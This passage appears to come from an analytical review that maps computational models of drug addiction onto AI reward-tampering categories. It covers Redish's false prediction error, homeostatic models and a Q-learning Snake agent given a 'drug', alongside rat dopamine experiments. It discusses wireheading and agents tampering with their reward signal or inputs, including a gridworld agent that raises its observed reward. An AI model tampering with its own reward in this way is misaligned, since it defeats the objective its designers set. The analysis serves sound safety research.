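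This reproduces a well-known result in rats. Rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day took a low and stable amount, while the intake of rats with six hours a day climbed over days to a level 200% higher. In the model, 23 hours without cocaine are enough for the setpoint to recover, but 18 are not. Suppose a user's setpoint has risen from 10 to 13 and a dose takes h from 7 to 10. With squared distances, the dose used to bring a reward of 9 and now brings 36 − 9 = 27. The dose is more rewarding because the user starts further from the setpoint, but it no longer takes the user all the way there. *The traps of adaptation* describes how set-point models in general use such a rise to explain tolerance and withdrawal.

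Keramati and colleagues also tested a new prediction. In their model, a rat waits to take a dose until h is far enough below the setpoint for that dose to carry it past. If the experimenter secretly makes the doses much smaller, the next dose will fall short, and the rat should take several in quick succession to catch up. Earlier set-point models assumed that a rat takes a dose as soon as h drops below the setpoint, so they predict no such burst. Keramati and colleagues cut the dose from 1 to 0.125 milligrams partway through a session with 21 rats. The first two gaps between doses after the cut were significantly shorter than the later ones, as the new model predicted.

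This is good evidence that rats regulate their cocaine level, which a constant R gives them no reason to do. It is weaker evidence about how they learn, because rats would still space their doses if the drug relieved a need and produced a false δ at the same time.

### Which formal category each version fits

The plain large-R model doesn't specify how the drug produces its reward. A learner that receives R = 5 from a delicious food will have the same V, δ and preferences as one that receives R = 5 from an electrode. The formal category depends on where the 5 comes from, so behaviour alone isn't enough to identify it.

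Suppose first that the substance is unusually rewarding but acts through the ordinary senses. The only problem then is that the reward function rewards something it ideally wouldn't, so the reward is misspecified, as in the boat race. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recommends a better specification for such cases. For tampering, it recommends a design in which the agent can't control its own reward signal.

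Rational addiction isn't even reward misspecification when judged by the person's own utility, because that utility is also the reward. It is misspecification only by some other standard, such as health.

A drug that acts directly on the circuit that produces R makes the reward independent of food, water or anything else the circuit normally responds to. This is reward function tampering, the category in which Everitt and colleagues put hedonic drugs. I would accept this classification for a drug known to act on R, but cocaine's best-known effect is on dopamine. If dopamine carries δ, cocaine acts after R has entered the calculation. That is a reason to doubt that cocaine tampers with the reward function, even though its effect on dopamine is what makes it look like the obvious example.

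The homeostatic version most closely matches reward-input tampering. The reward function correctly computes the fall in drive, but from a false reading of the need. Saccharin is the clearest case, since its sweet taste plays the same role as a fake diamond taped to the lens. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, also uses the term reward-input tampering for an artificial agent that can reset its own needs, because the reset changes the reward function's input but not the function itself.

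Cocaine fits this category less neatly than saccharin does. Keramati and colleagues suggest that h might be the background level of dopamine in the striatum, rather than the brief bursts that resemble δ. Cocaine does raise that level, so in a narrow sense h is accurate. It is false only if the level is supposed to represent something else, such as a need the animal has met. It seems plausible that the level does represent something else, but the model doesn't establish this.

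The setpoint is a setting of the reward function, like Θ^R, so a drug that raises it changes the function. On this model, cocaine would corrupt the function's input within minutes and the function itself over days or weeks. The change to the function is probably a side effect rather than something the learner has a reason to cause, since a higher setpoint leaves it with a larger unmet need.

### An addicted agent in the game of Snake

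*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) adds a drug to Snake, a game in which the learner steers a constantly moving snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. The drug gives k times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by u cells, so eating it increases the immediate reward and makes the rest of the game harder.

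The board was 8×8 and the snake started at length 4. A seed was worth 20 points and γ was 0.9. The agent used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that stores a value for each action in each state. The team trained the agent 20 times in each of three settings, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran each test 100 times.

They count an agent as addicted if the drug leaves it in a worse position but it still values taking the drug more highly than the alternative:

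k × 20 + γV(after drug) > 20 + γV(after alternative)

The drug's extra reward, (k − 1) × 20, therefore has to outweigh γ times the difference between the two later values. That difference can't exceed the largest possible V, which Behzadan and colleagues take to be the reward for filling every free cell with seeds, 20 × (n² − L₀), where n is the width of the board and L₀ the snake's starting length. This gives a sufficient condition for addiction:

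(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

They also require k/u to be below 1, so that the drug gives less reward per cell of added length than seeds do. On this board n² − L₀ is 64 − 4 = 60.

| Setting | k | u | (k − 1)/γ, to exceed 60 | k/u, to be below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug has no effect | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | undefined |
| Weak drug | 1.5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.75 |

The strong drug satisfies only the second condition, although Behzadan and colleagues say they chose it to satisfy both. For it to satisfy the first, k would have to be above 55 and u would then have to be larger still, so a single drug would stretch the snake over at least 60 of the board's 64 cells.

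The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the strong drug could still have produced addiction. The limit of 60 is loose, because with γ = 0.9 even a snake that ate a seed on every move forever would have a value of only 10 seeds. But k = 6 would fail even with a limit of 10, because 5.6 is less than 10. The experiment therefore doesn't verify the mathematical result.

Agents for which the drug had no effect scored significantly higher than the others, in both training and tests. The agents with an active drug levelled off at lower scores, and the strong-drug agents did better than the weak-drug ones. Both drug groups ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, so their behaviour was far from compulsive. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned a balanced but mediocre strategy, and that more exploration might fix it.

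The lower scores aren't strong evidence of addiction either. In the comparison setting, the drug gave no reward and didn't lengthen the snake, so the active drugs differed from it in two ways. Even a snake that ran into a few drugs by accident would grow by 4 or 8 cells each time and be more likely to crash. A drug with u = 8 and no reward would have separated the two effects, but the team didn't test one.

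The definition also has a problem. Each side of the inequality is the total discounted reward the agent expects from a choice. If those expectations are correct, an agent that meets the definition is choosing as it should by its own discounted standard, and goes wrong only by the undiscounted total that Behzadan and colleagues name as the objective. This makes it impatient, rather like one of Becker and Murphy's rational addicts.

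Behzadan and colleagues call the behaviour wireheading, but the snake never alters its reward function or the information that function receives. The designers wrote a rule that gives reward for drugs, and the agent obtained that reward, so under Everitt and colleagues' definitions this is a misspecified reward. Behzadan and colleagues also present their analysis as an extension of Redish's model, and they correctly summarise his idea of a dopamine surge that no change in value can cancel, but their equations contain no such surge. The drug enters only as k × 20 in the reward, which ordinary Q-learning can fully predict, so δ can fall to zero for the drug as it does for the seed.

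## The drug as a false prediction error

In the 2004 model, Redish let the drug act on δ directly. When the learner enters a state where it receives the drug, the error is

δ = max{γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

D is the dopamine surge that the drug produces chemically. The exponent d is the delay before the learner reaches the next state, so γ^d discounts both the reward and the value of that state. The max makes δ the larger of D and the ordinary error plus D, so δ never falls below D, however high V(now) climbs.

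The same formula can be written more simply:

δ = max{ordinary error, 0} + D

So the drug discards every negative error and then adds D. (Read literally, the formula would discard negative errors even when D is zero. Redish writes that it reduces to the ordinary rule in that case, so the floor must apply only when the learner receives a drug.)

Redish's simulations combined several discount rates, so the learner discounts the future roughly as people do, steeply at first and more gently later. In Redish's model the surge causes addiction, whereas some theories attribute it to this kind of impatience. The surge causes addiction just as well without discounting, so the example below sets γ to 1.

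### A worked example

Suppose a dose brings R = 1 and D = 0.025, the values in Redish's simulations. Nothing of value follows it, and η = 0.1. While V is below 1, the ordinary error is positive and δ = 1.025 − V, so learning looks almost the same as it does for juice. V passes 1 on the 36th dose. From then on the ordinary error is negative, but the drug cancels it and δ stays at 0.025. Each further dose adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to V, so V grows without limit. After 400 more doses V passes 2, and the learner values the drug more than a natural reward twice as large.

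| Receipts so far | V under Redish's rule | V if D is only added to δ | V with no D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.651 |
| 36 | 1.002 | 1.002 | 0.977 |
| 100 | 1.162 | 1.025 | 1.000 |
| 436 | 2.002 | 1.025 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 3.412 | 1.025 | 1.000 |

For the first few dozen doses, the three learners are hard to tell apart. Redish's learner then gradually becomes compulsive, although the drug's effect on dopamine is the same at the thousandth dose as at the first. The model can therefore explain why casual use turns into addiction without assuming that the brain becomes more or less sensitive to the drug.

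### Why the floor matters

Without the max (third column), V cancels the surge once it reaches 1.025, just as it would cancel a natural reward of that size. So even someone who could record δ and V perfectly couldn't tell whether the drug had falsified the error or delivered a slightly larger reward.

Discarding negative errors wouldn't make V grow without limit on its own either, so both the surge and the floor are needed. With D = 0, V would climb to 1 and stop, because a constant reward of 1 produces no positive error once the learner predicts it. If the reward varied, V would rise towards the largest reward the learner had ever received.

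Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, reach the same conclusion about the max. They write that without it, the drug's value settles after a few learning steps, and the model behaves the same after long use as after short use. The claim that drugs corrupt the learning signal and not the reward therefore depends on noncompensability, because a surge that the learner can cancel functions as a reward.

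The evidence that a brain has such a floor seems insufficient. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that cocaine sets off dopamine bursts in rats that follow the drug's concentration in the brain and are unrelated to what the animal does or sees. They infer that learning can't compensate for these bursts. But D is just as constant in the third column of the table, where V cancels it by making the rest of δ negative. To establish a floor, one would have to show that a negative error can't offset the surge.

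There is a plausible reason why the learned prediction might not cancel the drug's surge. Redish notes, in discussing what happens when a reward stops coming, that dopamine neurons pause far less strongly than they burst. They fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to fire less. Suppose the deepest possible pause contributes −0.01 to δ and the drug's surge contributes 0.025. Then δ can't drop below 0.015, and V grows by at least 0.0015 with every dose. If this guess about the mechanism is right, the floor on δ is a side effect of ordinary biology, and a surge weaker than the deepest pause would act as an ordinary reward.

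The floor has an odd consequence, which Dezfouli and colleagues work out for their own version of the model. Suppose an animal presses a lever, gets the drug and then receives a severe shock. The state after the drug correctly acquires a terrible value, say −200. Under Redish's rule, the error for pressing the lever is

δ = max{1 − 200 − V + 0.025, 0.025} = 0.025

The animal has fully registered the shock, but the drug discards the negative error that should lower the lever's value. The lever therefore gains value with each shock. If the shock comes before the drug, the drug's surge doesn't interfere with that step, and the animal can learn to avoid the lever. Dezfouli and colleagues propose this difference as a test, but they doubt that real animals would ignore the later shock. They suggest that a softer operation than the max may be more accurate, or that punishment may also influence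 choices through a pathway that doesn't involve dopamine.

### What the model predicts

The model's most distinctive prediction is that drugs shouldn't show blocking, since even an expected dose leaves δ positive.

The value an added sound gains depends on D. With Redish's value of D = 0.025, the sound gains 0.0025 per pairing, or 0.05 over 20 pairings. The sound would gain about 0.51 over the same 20 pairings in an animal trained on the light and sound together from the start, so blocking would look nearly complete in a short experiment. With D = 0.5, the added sound would gain 1 over 20 pairings, and blocking would clearly fail. Finding blocking is therefore strong evidence against a large surge but only weak evidence against a small one.

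Sensitivity to price falls because V grows. If a dose costs 0.5 in effort or money, that is half the drug's value when V is 1 but only 5% of it when V is 10. For a natural reward, the proportion stops changing once V has settled. In Redish's simulations, each 0.1 added to the cost reduced the number of natural rewards chosen by about 15% of its starting level, and the number of drug doses by about 8%. Redish concludes that treatments that give patients vouchers for staying off a drug should work best early in the change from casual use to addiction, before the drug's value exceeds that of the vouchers.

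Finally, an experienced user should show two dopamine bursts, one at the cue and another at the drug. If D were only added to δ, the second burst would fade as the learner came to predict the drug, so this prediction depends on the floor too. The prediction is hard to test cleanly because cocaine also raises the background level of dopamine, so a rise in dopamine when the drug arrives isn't necessarily a positive δ.

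Even a lasting positive error wouldn't prove that the drug's chemistry causes it. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes a model in which the drug has no direct effect on dopamine. The error at the reward keeps coming back because the learner represents its situation too rigidly, so the same could happen with gambling or games. Experimenters can, however, test blocking and price sensitivity without measuring dopamine, as several later did.

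### Whether the value can grow forever

Redish calls it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug really grows without limit. The body adapts to cocaine in ways that probably cap its effect. To represent this, Redish ran simulations in which every R and D is multiplied by 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of doses so far. All values then stay finite, and Redish reports that the simulated agents behave much as before.

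It isn't obvious why they should. In the worked example, the factor makes the drug's V level off at about 1, so it never comes close to 2. But the factor also applies to natural rewards, so the alternative worth 2 shrinks too. If the learner's estimate of the alternative fell along with it, the drug would overtake it after about 80 receipts, compared with 436 in the original version, because everything else would have lost value. In the 2021 review, Redish mentions a similar possibility, in which the learner rescales its values and the drug drives all the others towards zero.

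The error is still noncompensable with the factor included. δ shrinks because the drug is losing its effect, and it would shrink at the same rate if the learner predicted nothing. So a drug whose value levels off doesn't refute the model, and experimenters have to find out why it levels off. However, because the factor multiplies R, this version of the drug now changes the reward.

The model explains abstinence less well. When the learner expects a dose and gets none, there is no surge and the ordinary rule applies, so V loses a tenth of its value each time. If V had reached 11 over about 4,000 doses, it would fall below 1 after 23 missed doses, but real addictions don't disappear so easily. Redish accepts that simple decay poorly describes what happens when a reward stops, especially because the old behaviour can return later, and suggests that a better account would let the learner create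 new states.

Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, objects that many people recover without treatment, often for reasons of their own. Any model in which the drug's pull can only strengthen with use has trouble explaining this. A version with a limit on V has less trouble, but neither version explains what would make a heavy user stop long enough for the decay to begin.

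### A baseline that catches up

Later models built on Redish's idea. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still counts his approach among the dominant ones, and describes newer versions in which drug-biased prediction errors spread through a hierarchy of more and less abstract states.

Dezfouli and colleagues were the first to substantially fix the problem of unlimited growth in Redish's model. They had three objections to the model. First, the decay factor keeps values finite, but its use to a decision-maker is unclear. Second, an experiment had by then found blocking with cocaine. Third, in Redish's main model, a long history of drug use doesn't change how the learner handles food or money, whereas cocaine users respond less to money than other people do.

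Their repair is to measure every reward against a baseline, ρ:

δ = max{R + V(next) − V(now) + D, D} − ρ

ρ = average reward per action + κ

The model subtracts ρ at each step instead of discounting by γ, where ρ is roughly the reward the learner could have earned in that time. The extra term κ is zero in a healthy learner. It rises slightly with every dose and falls slightly with every natural reward.

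At each step in the simulations, V moves 20% of the way to its target, the average reward moves 0.5%, and κ moves 0.03% of the way to its maximum of 2. D is 15, so at first the surge raises V quickly. The baseline ρ takes hundreds of doses to reach D. Once it does, the floor is no longer above zero and V stops growing. V later falls somewhat as κ continues to rise.

Because the baseline changes slowly, a new user and an experienced one behave differently even though V has a limit. Dezfouli and colleagues gave the model a choice between freezing, for a small penalty of 2, and pressing a lever, which brought a shock of −200 followed by a reward. The model never learned to press the lever for a natural reward, but it began to press it for the drug after long use. Similarly, in earlier experiments with rats, a signal associated with shock suppressed cocaine-seeking after limited use but not after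 prolonged use, and always suppressed sugar-seeking.

The baseline also affects choices that don't involve the drug. In another simulation, the model chose between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 15 after seven. Subtracting ρ for each step makes the options worth 1 − ρ and 15 − 7ρ, so waiting is better only if ρ is below about 2.33. A healthy learner that always waits averages 15/7, or about 2.14, per step, which is slightly below that threshold. Adding a κ of 0.2 raises ρ above it, so the learner prefers the smaller, earlier reward. The formula for κ gives about 0.06 after 100 doses and about 0.28 after 500. In the simulations, the model chose the larger reward less often as its previous drug exposure increased.

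The repair changes the kind of fault the drug causes, because the learner now treats the surge as a reward. The learner needs to know its average reward, but its only measure of how well things went is δ, which the drug has corrupted. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore have it infer from δ the reward that would have produced that error. When the floor isn't in force, the inferred reward is R + D. In the simulations, the drug's ordinary reward R is 2 and the surge D is 15, so the learner records a reward of 17. This value enters the average, and the learner slowly adjusts its expectations to match.

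This makes the model closer to a large R than to Redish's false error. Dezfouli and colleagues say their D is compensable, which is why they predict blocking. The model keeps little of the false error except its strange treatment of a punishment that follows the drug. Redish later classed the model as homeostatic, alongside the set-point models of cocaine. The raised baseline is equally ambiguous, because subtracting κ from every δ has the same effect as subtracting it from every R.

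### Update corruption

In Redish's original model, the reward and its inputs are intact and only the prediction error δ is false. This is update corruption, which is not one of the two kinds of tampering that Everitt and colleagues define.

Adding δ to the definitions' list of things an agent could tamper with would not remove the difference between the two kinds of fault, because they also have opposite effects on how much reward the learner collects. Suppose Redish's learner repeatedly chooses between the drug, which brings a reward of 1, and an alternative that brings 2. It has already learned the alternative's value, and it picks each option in proportion to its value.

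| Drug receipts so far | V of the drug | Share of choices going to the drug | Average reward per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 33% | 1.67 |
| 436 | 2 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 1,236 | 4 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 6,836 | 18 | 90% | 1.10 |

This learner gets less reward as it learns, whereas the gridworld agent's tampering tripled its observed reward. Causing the false error can't be an instrumental goal because the error lowers observed reward, and a reward-maximising agent that understood its situation would want to keep D out of its updates. This is also why Redish, unlike Becker and Murphy, calls addiction inherently irrational. The user ends up choosing a smaller reward over a larger one, as measured by the user's own R.

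The example depends on the learner sometimes choosing the worse option. A learner that always took the higher-valued option, and already knew about the alternative, would never take the drug, so D would never accumulate. In this model, someone becomes addicted by using the drug while it is the best option available or while still experimenting.

Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to outer alignment, which concerns whether the training process rewards the right thing. Update corruption looks more like a failure of inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system ends up pursuing what the process rewarded. In update corruption, the reward is right but the learned preferences are wrong. The match is loose, though, because discussions of inner alignment deal with a learned model that pursues goals of its own, and V is just a set of stored numbers.

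A real drug probably does more than create a false prediction error. Even in Redish's model, it supplies an ordinary reward (R) as well as the dopamine surge (D), and the two may come from the same chemistry. Dezfouli and colleagues interpret R as the drug's euphoria and cite experiments in which mice found cocaine rewarding only if it could block the protein that clears dopamine away. Manu cites mice that lack dopamine and still develop a preference for cocaine. These findings point to different conclusions about whether cocaine's reward depends on dopamine, and neither separates R from D. But the second suggests that cocaine can attract an animal without a dopamine surge, in which case a false δ can't be its only effect.

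### How close it comes to feedback tampering

The closest match to update corruption in Everitt and colleagues' scheme is feedback tampering, in which an agent interferes with the training of its reward function. In both cases, a false training signal corrupts something the system learns. Here δ corresponds to the feedback and V to the learned reward function. V also plays part of a reward function's role, because the learner uses it to choose actions.

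In *Dual-System Learning Models and Drugs of Abuse*, Simon and Daw (2012) argue that dopamine is the wrong kind of error signal to train a learned reward function. A brain that plans ahead needs such a function to record how rewarding each state is in itself. If dopamine trained it, a drug might inflate the record by exaggerating the errors, and the comparison with reward tampering would be exact. But when a light predicts juice, dopamine neurons burst at the light, as a signal that trains V should. A signal that trained estimates of immediate reward would not respond to the light, because the light itself brings no reward and the animal expects none at that moment.

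This argument is good for the classic recordings but weaker for dopamine in general. Simon and Daw assume that dopamine neurons carry much the same signal wherever they project, and they support this only with what they call anecdotal reports. Some of the dopamine neurons whose activity doesn't resemble a prediction error could in principle train a reward function, and a drug that acted on those would come much closer to feedback tampering.

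Even for the neurons that do carry δ, the drug's effect differs from feedback tampering. A learned reward function produces the observed reward, so an agent that corrupts that function's training changes the R it will receive from then on. Corrupting V leaves the rewards unchanged. The drug still delivers 1 and the alternative still delivers 2, whatever values the learner has assigned to them. An agent can therefore have a motive for feedback tampering, but it gains nothing from the false δ.

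An agent can also correct V from its own experience, because V is a prediction and each new reward is evidence about whether it is right. The agent can't correct a learned reward function this way, because that function defines what counts as a good outcome, so someone else has to notice if it is wrong. In Redish's model, every dose provides evidence against V, such as a reward of 1 when the learner predicted 2 or 4, but the floor discards that evidence.

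Several of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues propose remove the agent's reason to tamper, so they wouldn't help a learner with a false δ, which has no such reason. However, one of their designs treats feedback as evidence about a reward function that the agent can't change, and the agent doesn't update on feedback from a source it knows is untrustworthy. Similarly, a learner that knew how much of each error came from the drug could subtract that amount, D, and restore the negative errors. A temporal-difference learner can't do this, because it receives δ as a single number that doesn't show how much the drug contributed.

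## Experiments that separate a reward from a prediction error

An expected reward stops producing a prediction error, however large the reward is, but in Redish's model a drug produces a false error with every dose, even when the animal expects it. Researchers have looked for this difference in animals given cocaine or an opioid, and in animals whose dopamine neurons they activated with light. The cocaine results mostly count against Redish's model. The results from light activation conflict, but one of them is the best evidence so far that dopamine can act as a false error.

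### Two tests with cocaine

In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) ran the blocking test with cocaine and found blocking: after one signal had come to predict the drug, the animals learned little about a second signal that accompanied it. Dezfouli and colleagues had to accommodate this result when they revised the model.

The strength of this evidence against a false error depends on the size of D, because only D escapes blocking. The table extends the earlier example of 20 pairings under Redish's rule to other values of D, again with R = 1 and η = 0.1. The comparison animals get the light and the sound together from the start.

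| D | Sound's value when the light already predicts the drug | Sound's value in comparison animals | First as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 80% |

The cocaine result is therefore hard to reconcile with a D of 0.5, but at Redish's own value of 0.025 a short experiment would probably miss the failure of blocking. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) gives some idea of how sensitive these experiments are. In its initial demonstration of ordinary blocking, with sucrose in 23 rats, the difference between the blocked and comparison groups wasn't significant on the first test trial (p = 0.095) and became clear only over three trials (p = 0.003). If complete blocking is this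 hard to detect in one trial, a similar test is unlikely to distinguish it from blocking that is 90% complete.

More training would help distinguish the two accounts. With D = 0.025, the added sound takes about 183 pairings to reach half the value it has in the comparison animals. If the drug is only a reward, the sound's value stays near zero however many pairings there are.

The size of D matters much less in a second test. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) gave rats less cocaine than they had learned to expect, and the rats pressed less for it. If V starts at 1 and the smaller dose brings R = 0.5, an ordinary learner has an error of −0.5 and lowers V by 0.05. Under Redish's rule, the drug discards the negative error, and V rises by 0.1 × D. The two accounts predict changes in opposite directions, so under Redish's rule even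 a tiny D should have prevented the decline.

A false error could still be consistent with this result if the floor exists only because dopamine neurons can't pause very deeply. A small enough dose would then let δ go negative. In the earlier example, the deepest pause contributed −0.01 to δ and the drug's surge contributed 0.025. Cutting the dose to a fifth reduces the surge to 0.005, so δ is −0.005 and V can fall. But V falls by only 0.0005 per dose, so it would take 200 doses to lose 0.1. A rat whose pressing dropped quickly must have registered a larger negative error.

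### Adding dopamine to an expected reward

Cocaine may supply a reward and a false prediction error at once, and an experimenter can't use it to give one without the other. Optogenetic stimulation is more selective. A virus makes the dopamine neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, and the experimenter can then make those neurons fire at a chosen moment by sending light through an optical fibre in the brain.

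Steinberg and colleagues taught rats that a sound meant sucrose, then added a flashing light to the sound for four days. In one group, they stimulated the dopamine neurons for a second at a time, at 20 pulses a second, whenever the rat received sucrose. The next day they showed the rats the flashing light alone. On the first trial, the rats stimulated during sucrose spent more time at the sucrose port than either of two comparison groups: rats stimulated between trials, and littermates whose neurons did not respond to the light used for stimulation. The effect was short-lived, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

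Raising dopamine at the moment of an expected reward can undo blocking. This would happen if the dopamine acted as a false prediction error, but also if it acted as an extra reward, since a larger reward than expected also restores learning about an added cue.

Steinberg and colleagues tried to rule this out by stimulating rats while they drank one of two flavours of sucrose. If the stimulation made sucrose more rewarding, the rats should have come to prefer that flavour, and they didn't. This control seems less decisive than it first appears. A false error would also raise the value of whatever came just before it, including a flavour, so the absence of a preference is awkward for both accounts. (The taste and the stimulation may have come too close together for the taste to act as a predictor.)

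The team also stimulated the neurons when an expected reward failed to come. Rats normally stop visiting the port when the sucrose stops, but the stimulated rats visited much more than the others, and some of the difference remained a day later without stimulation. A drug that cancelled negative errors would have this effect. But the stimulated rats responded less than they had before the sucrose stopped, and a floor like Redish's would have prevented any decline. Steinberg and colleagues suggest that their stimulation may have only partly offset the natural pause in dopamine firing, or that other circuits suppressed the behaviour.

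### Letting the animal expect the stimulation

If dopamine stimulation is a reward, an animal should be able to learn to expect it. In *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving the stimulation both before and after the new cue appeared.

They began by repeating the earlier experiment in 15 rats, and dopamine stimulation again undid blocking. Then they trained 36 rats, in four groups, for 12 days with a visual cue that predicted sucrose pellets. From the seventh day, one group also received two seconds of stimulation, at 20 pulses a second, when the pellets arrived. At 16 trials a day, these rats had 96 chances to learn that the cue now predicted both. The team then added a sound for 24 trials, with the same pellets and stimulation. If the stimulation was a reward, the visual cue already predicted it, so the sound should have stayed blocked.

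Blocking still failed. The share of time the rats spent at the food port differed by less than half a percentage point between the added cue and an unblocked comparison cue. In each of the other three groups, the share was lower during the added cue by about 10 points or more. One of these groups received light but lacked the light-sensitive protein, another received stimulation between trials, and the third received stimulation with the comparison cue's pellets.

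The 96 trials were probably enough for the rats to learn to expect the stimulation. The team's simulations use a learning rate of 0.05, and at that rate less than 1% of the initial gap would remain. The reward account could still be right if rats learn about stimulation far more slowly than about food, but nothing else in the experiment suggests that they do. In *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary on work that separates the same two accounts, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) also conclude that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error and not simply by changing the perceived value of the reward.

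It is less clear that the error is noncompensable. The model that Usypchuk and colleagues call the error model is

δ = (1 − s) × ordinary error + s

where s is the strength of the stimulation, between 0 and 1. The stimulation replaces part of the natural signal instead of adding to it. At s = 1 nothing natural is left, δ is 1 on every trial, and V grows without limit. At any lower strength V eventually settles. If nothing of value follows the reward, δ reaches zero when

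V = R + s/(1 − s)

so V stops at R + 1 if s is 0.5, and at R + 9 if s is 0.9. Below full strength, then, the learner can still compensate for the stimulation, though it may need a long time. With a learning rate of 0.05, 96 trials would shrink the error to 9% of its starting size if s is 0.5, but only to 62% if s is 0.9. For blocking to fail as completely as it did, the stimulation must have overridden most of the natural signal.

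Light makes dopamine neurons fire regardless of their inputs, so it acts after the brain has subtracted the prediction. Cocaine instead prolongs the effect of the dopamine that neurons release, and they can still release less when the animal expects the drug. The experiment therefore shows how a false prediction error (δ) affects learning, but not that cocaine produces one.

The time an animal spends at the food port also can't show whether V was growing without limit. In the simulations, that time is an S-shaped function of V that levels off, so a V of 3 and a V of 10 produce practically the same behaviour. Detecting runaway values requires a task in which the animal's response can still increase when V is high.

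### Working for stimulation

In *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues (2019) had rats hold down a lever for a set time to earn each burst of stimulation. The rats could earn many bursts in a trial, and the strength of the bursts varied only between trials. If each burst is an error that no prediction cancels, every burst should strengthen the tendency to press. In simulations by the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan, a rat that learns this way works faster and faster until it reaches its physical limit, even for moderate bursts.

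The rats instead worked at a roughly steady pace, which was faster when the stimulation was stronger. This was true of 22 rats that worked for electrical stimulation of a bundle of fibres that passes near the dopamine system, and of six that worked for light on the dopamine neurons themselves, with a medium strength of 20 pulses a second. Having reached the limit in earlier sessions wouldn't explain this result, because the rats should then have worked as fast as they could at every strength.

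The electrical stimulation might have produced a steady pace by acting as the reward, R, since the electrode mostly excites fibres that don't belong to dopamine neurons. The rats would then learn to expect the current, their pace would settle, and the dopamine bursts would fade. To check, the team measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens with a carbon-fibre sensor and found that the bursts didn't fade. Only two rats provided measurements of both dopamine and behaviour, so this evidence is weak, but the steady pace itself looks reliable. *Does phasic dopamine release cause policy updates?* (Carter, Cossette and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, again reported stable work rates below the maximum under repeated light stimulation.

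Dayan has proposed a way to reconcile this with the prediction-error hypothesis. The stimulation reaches only some of the dopamine neurons, and if the others learn to fire less when a burst is due, the total signal could still be zero. Shizgal and colleagues object that dopamine neurons fire only 3 to 5 times a second at rest, which leaves little room to fire less. Suppose that light drives a neuron at 20 impulses a second instead of its usual 4. This adds 16 impulses a second, and a neuron that falls silent removes only 4, so four neurons would have to fall silent for every one that the light reaches. At the highest strength in the experiment, 56 pulses a second, 13 would have to fall silent.

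In the mouse circuit that Campbell and colleagues described, expected stimulation produced a weaker dopamine response than unexpected stimulation, which gives Dayan's proposal a little support. But nobody has tested whether the reduction is large enough for the proposal to hold. The mouse study also didn't measure choices. Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, pointed out to Mesa that the team had looked only at facial expressions after training.

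Without Dayan's proposal, the simplest explanation for the steady pace is that dopamine itself acts as the reward, R. The animal learns what a burst is worth and works accordingly for as long as the bursts continue. Usypchuk and colleagues' experiment seems to rule out this explanation.

### Twenty pulses a second and fifty

The rate of stimulation might determine whether dopamine acts as a reward or a prediction error. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Millard et al., 2024) compared stimulation at 20 pulses a second, which roughly matches a natural prediction error, with stimulation at 50. At 20, rats worked for the stimulation only as long as every response earned it, and cues paired with it gained no value. At 50, they worked for it vigorously and treated it as a specific reward, like a particular food. The difference depended on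 how fast the impulses came, which changed how much dopamine the neurons released downstream, and not on the number of impulses.

This fits the blocking experiments, in which stimulation at 20 pulses a second acted more like an error than a reward. It also complicates the question of which part of the learner a drug corrupts. If the same neurons can carry δ at one rate and something like R at another, a drug that raises dopamine could act as either, perhaps depending on the dose.

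The rate can't be the whole explanation, because Shizgal and colleagues' rats worked steadily for 20 pulses a second in a task that required more than a single press. The lever may have been more attractive than 20 pulses a second alone would have made it, because it delivered the strongest stimulation in other trials. The two laboratories may also have activated different numbers of neurons.

### Learning without value

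The blocking experiments with sucrose and dopamine stimulation measured how long a rat waited at a food port. A rat might wait there because the cue has gained value or because the cue makes it think of food. In a temporal-difference learner, the prediction error δ changes only the value estimate V, so δ could explain only the first.

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, separated a reward from a prediction error by first training rats without food. In the first experiment, with two groups of eight rats, one neutral cue came to predict another, the target. The team then added a new cue to the first. The target still followed, so the rats should have learned nothing about the new cue. But on these eight trials, the team stimulated the dopamine neurons for one second as the target began. After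 these trials, the team taught the rats that the target meant food.

When the rats later heard the added cue, they went to the food port. They must have learned during the stimulated trials that the cue led to the target, and then connected the target with food. But they pressed a lever to hear the added cue no more than they did for a cue without well-timed stimulation. Pressing a lever to get a cue is a standard test of whether the cue has value in its own right, and the same rats passed it for the target, which had come directly before food.

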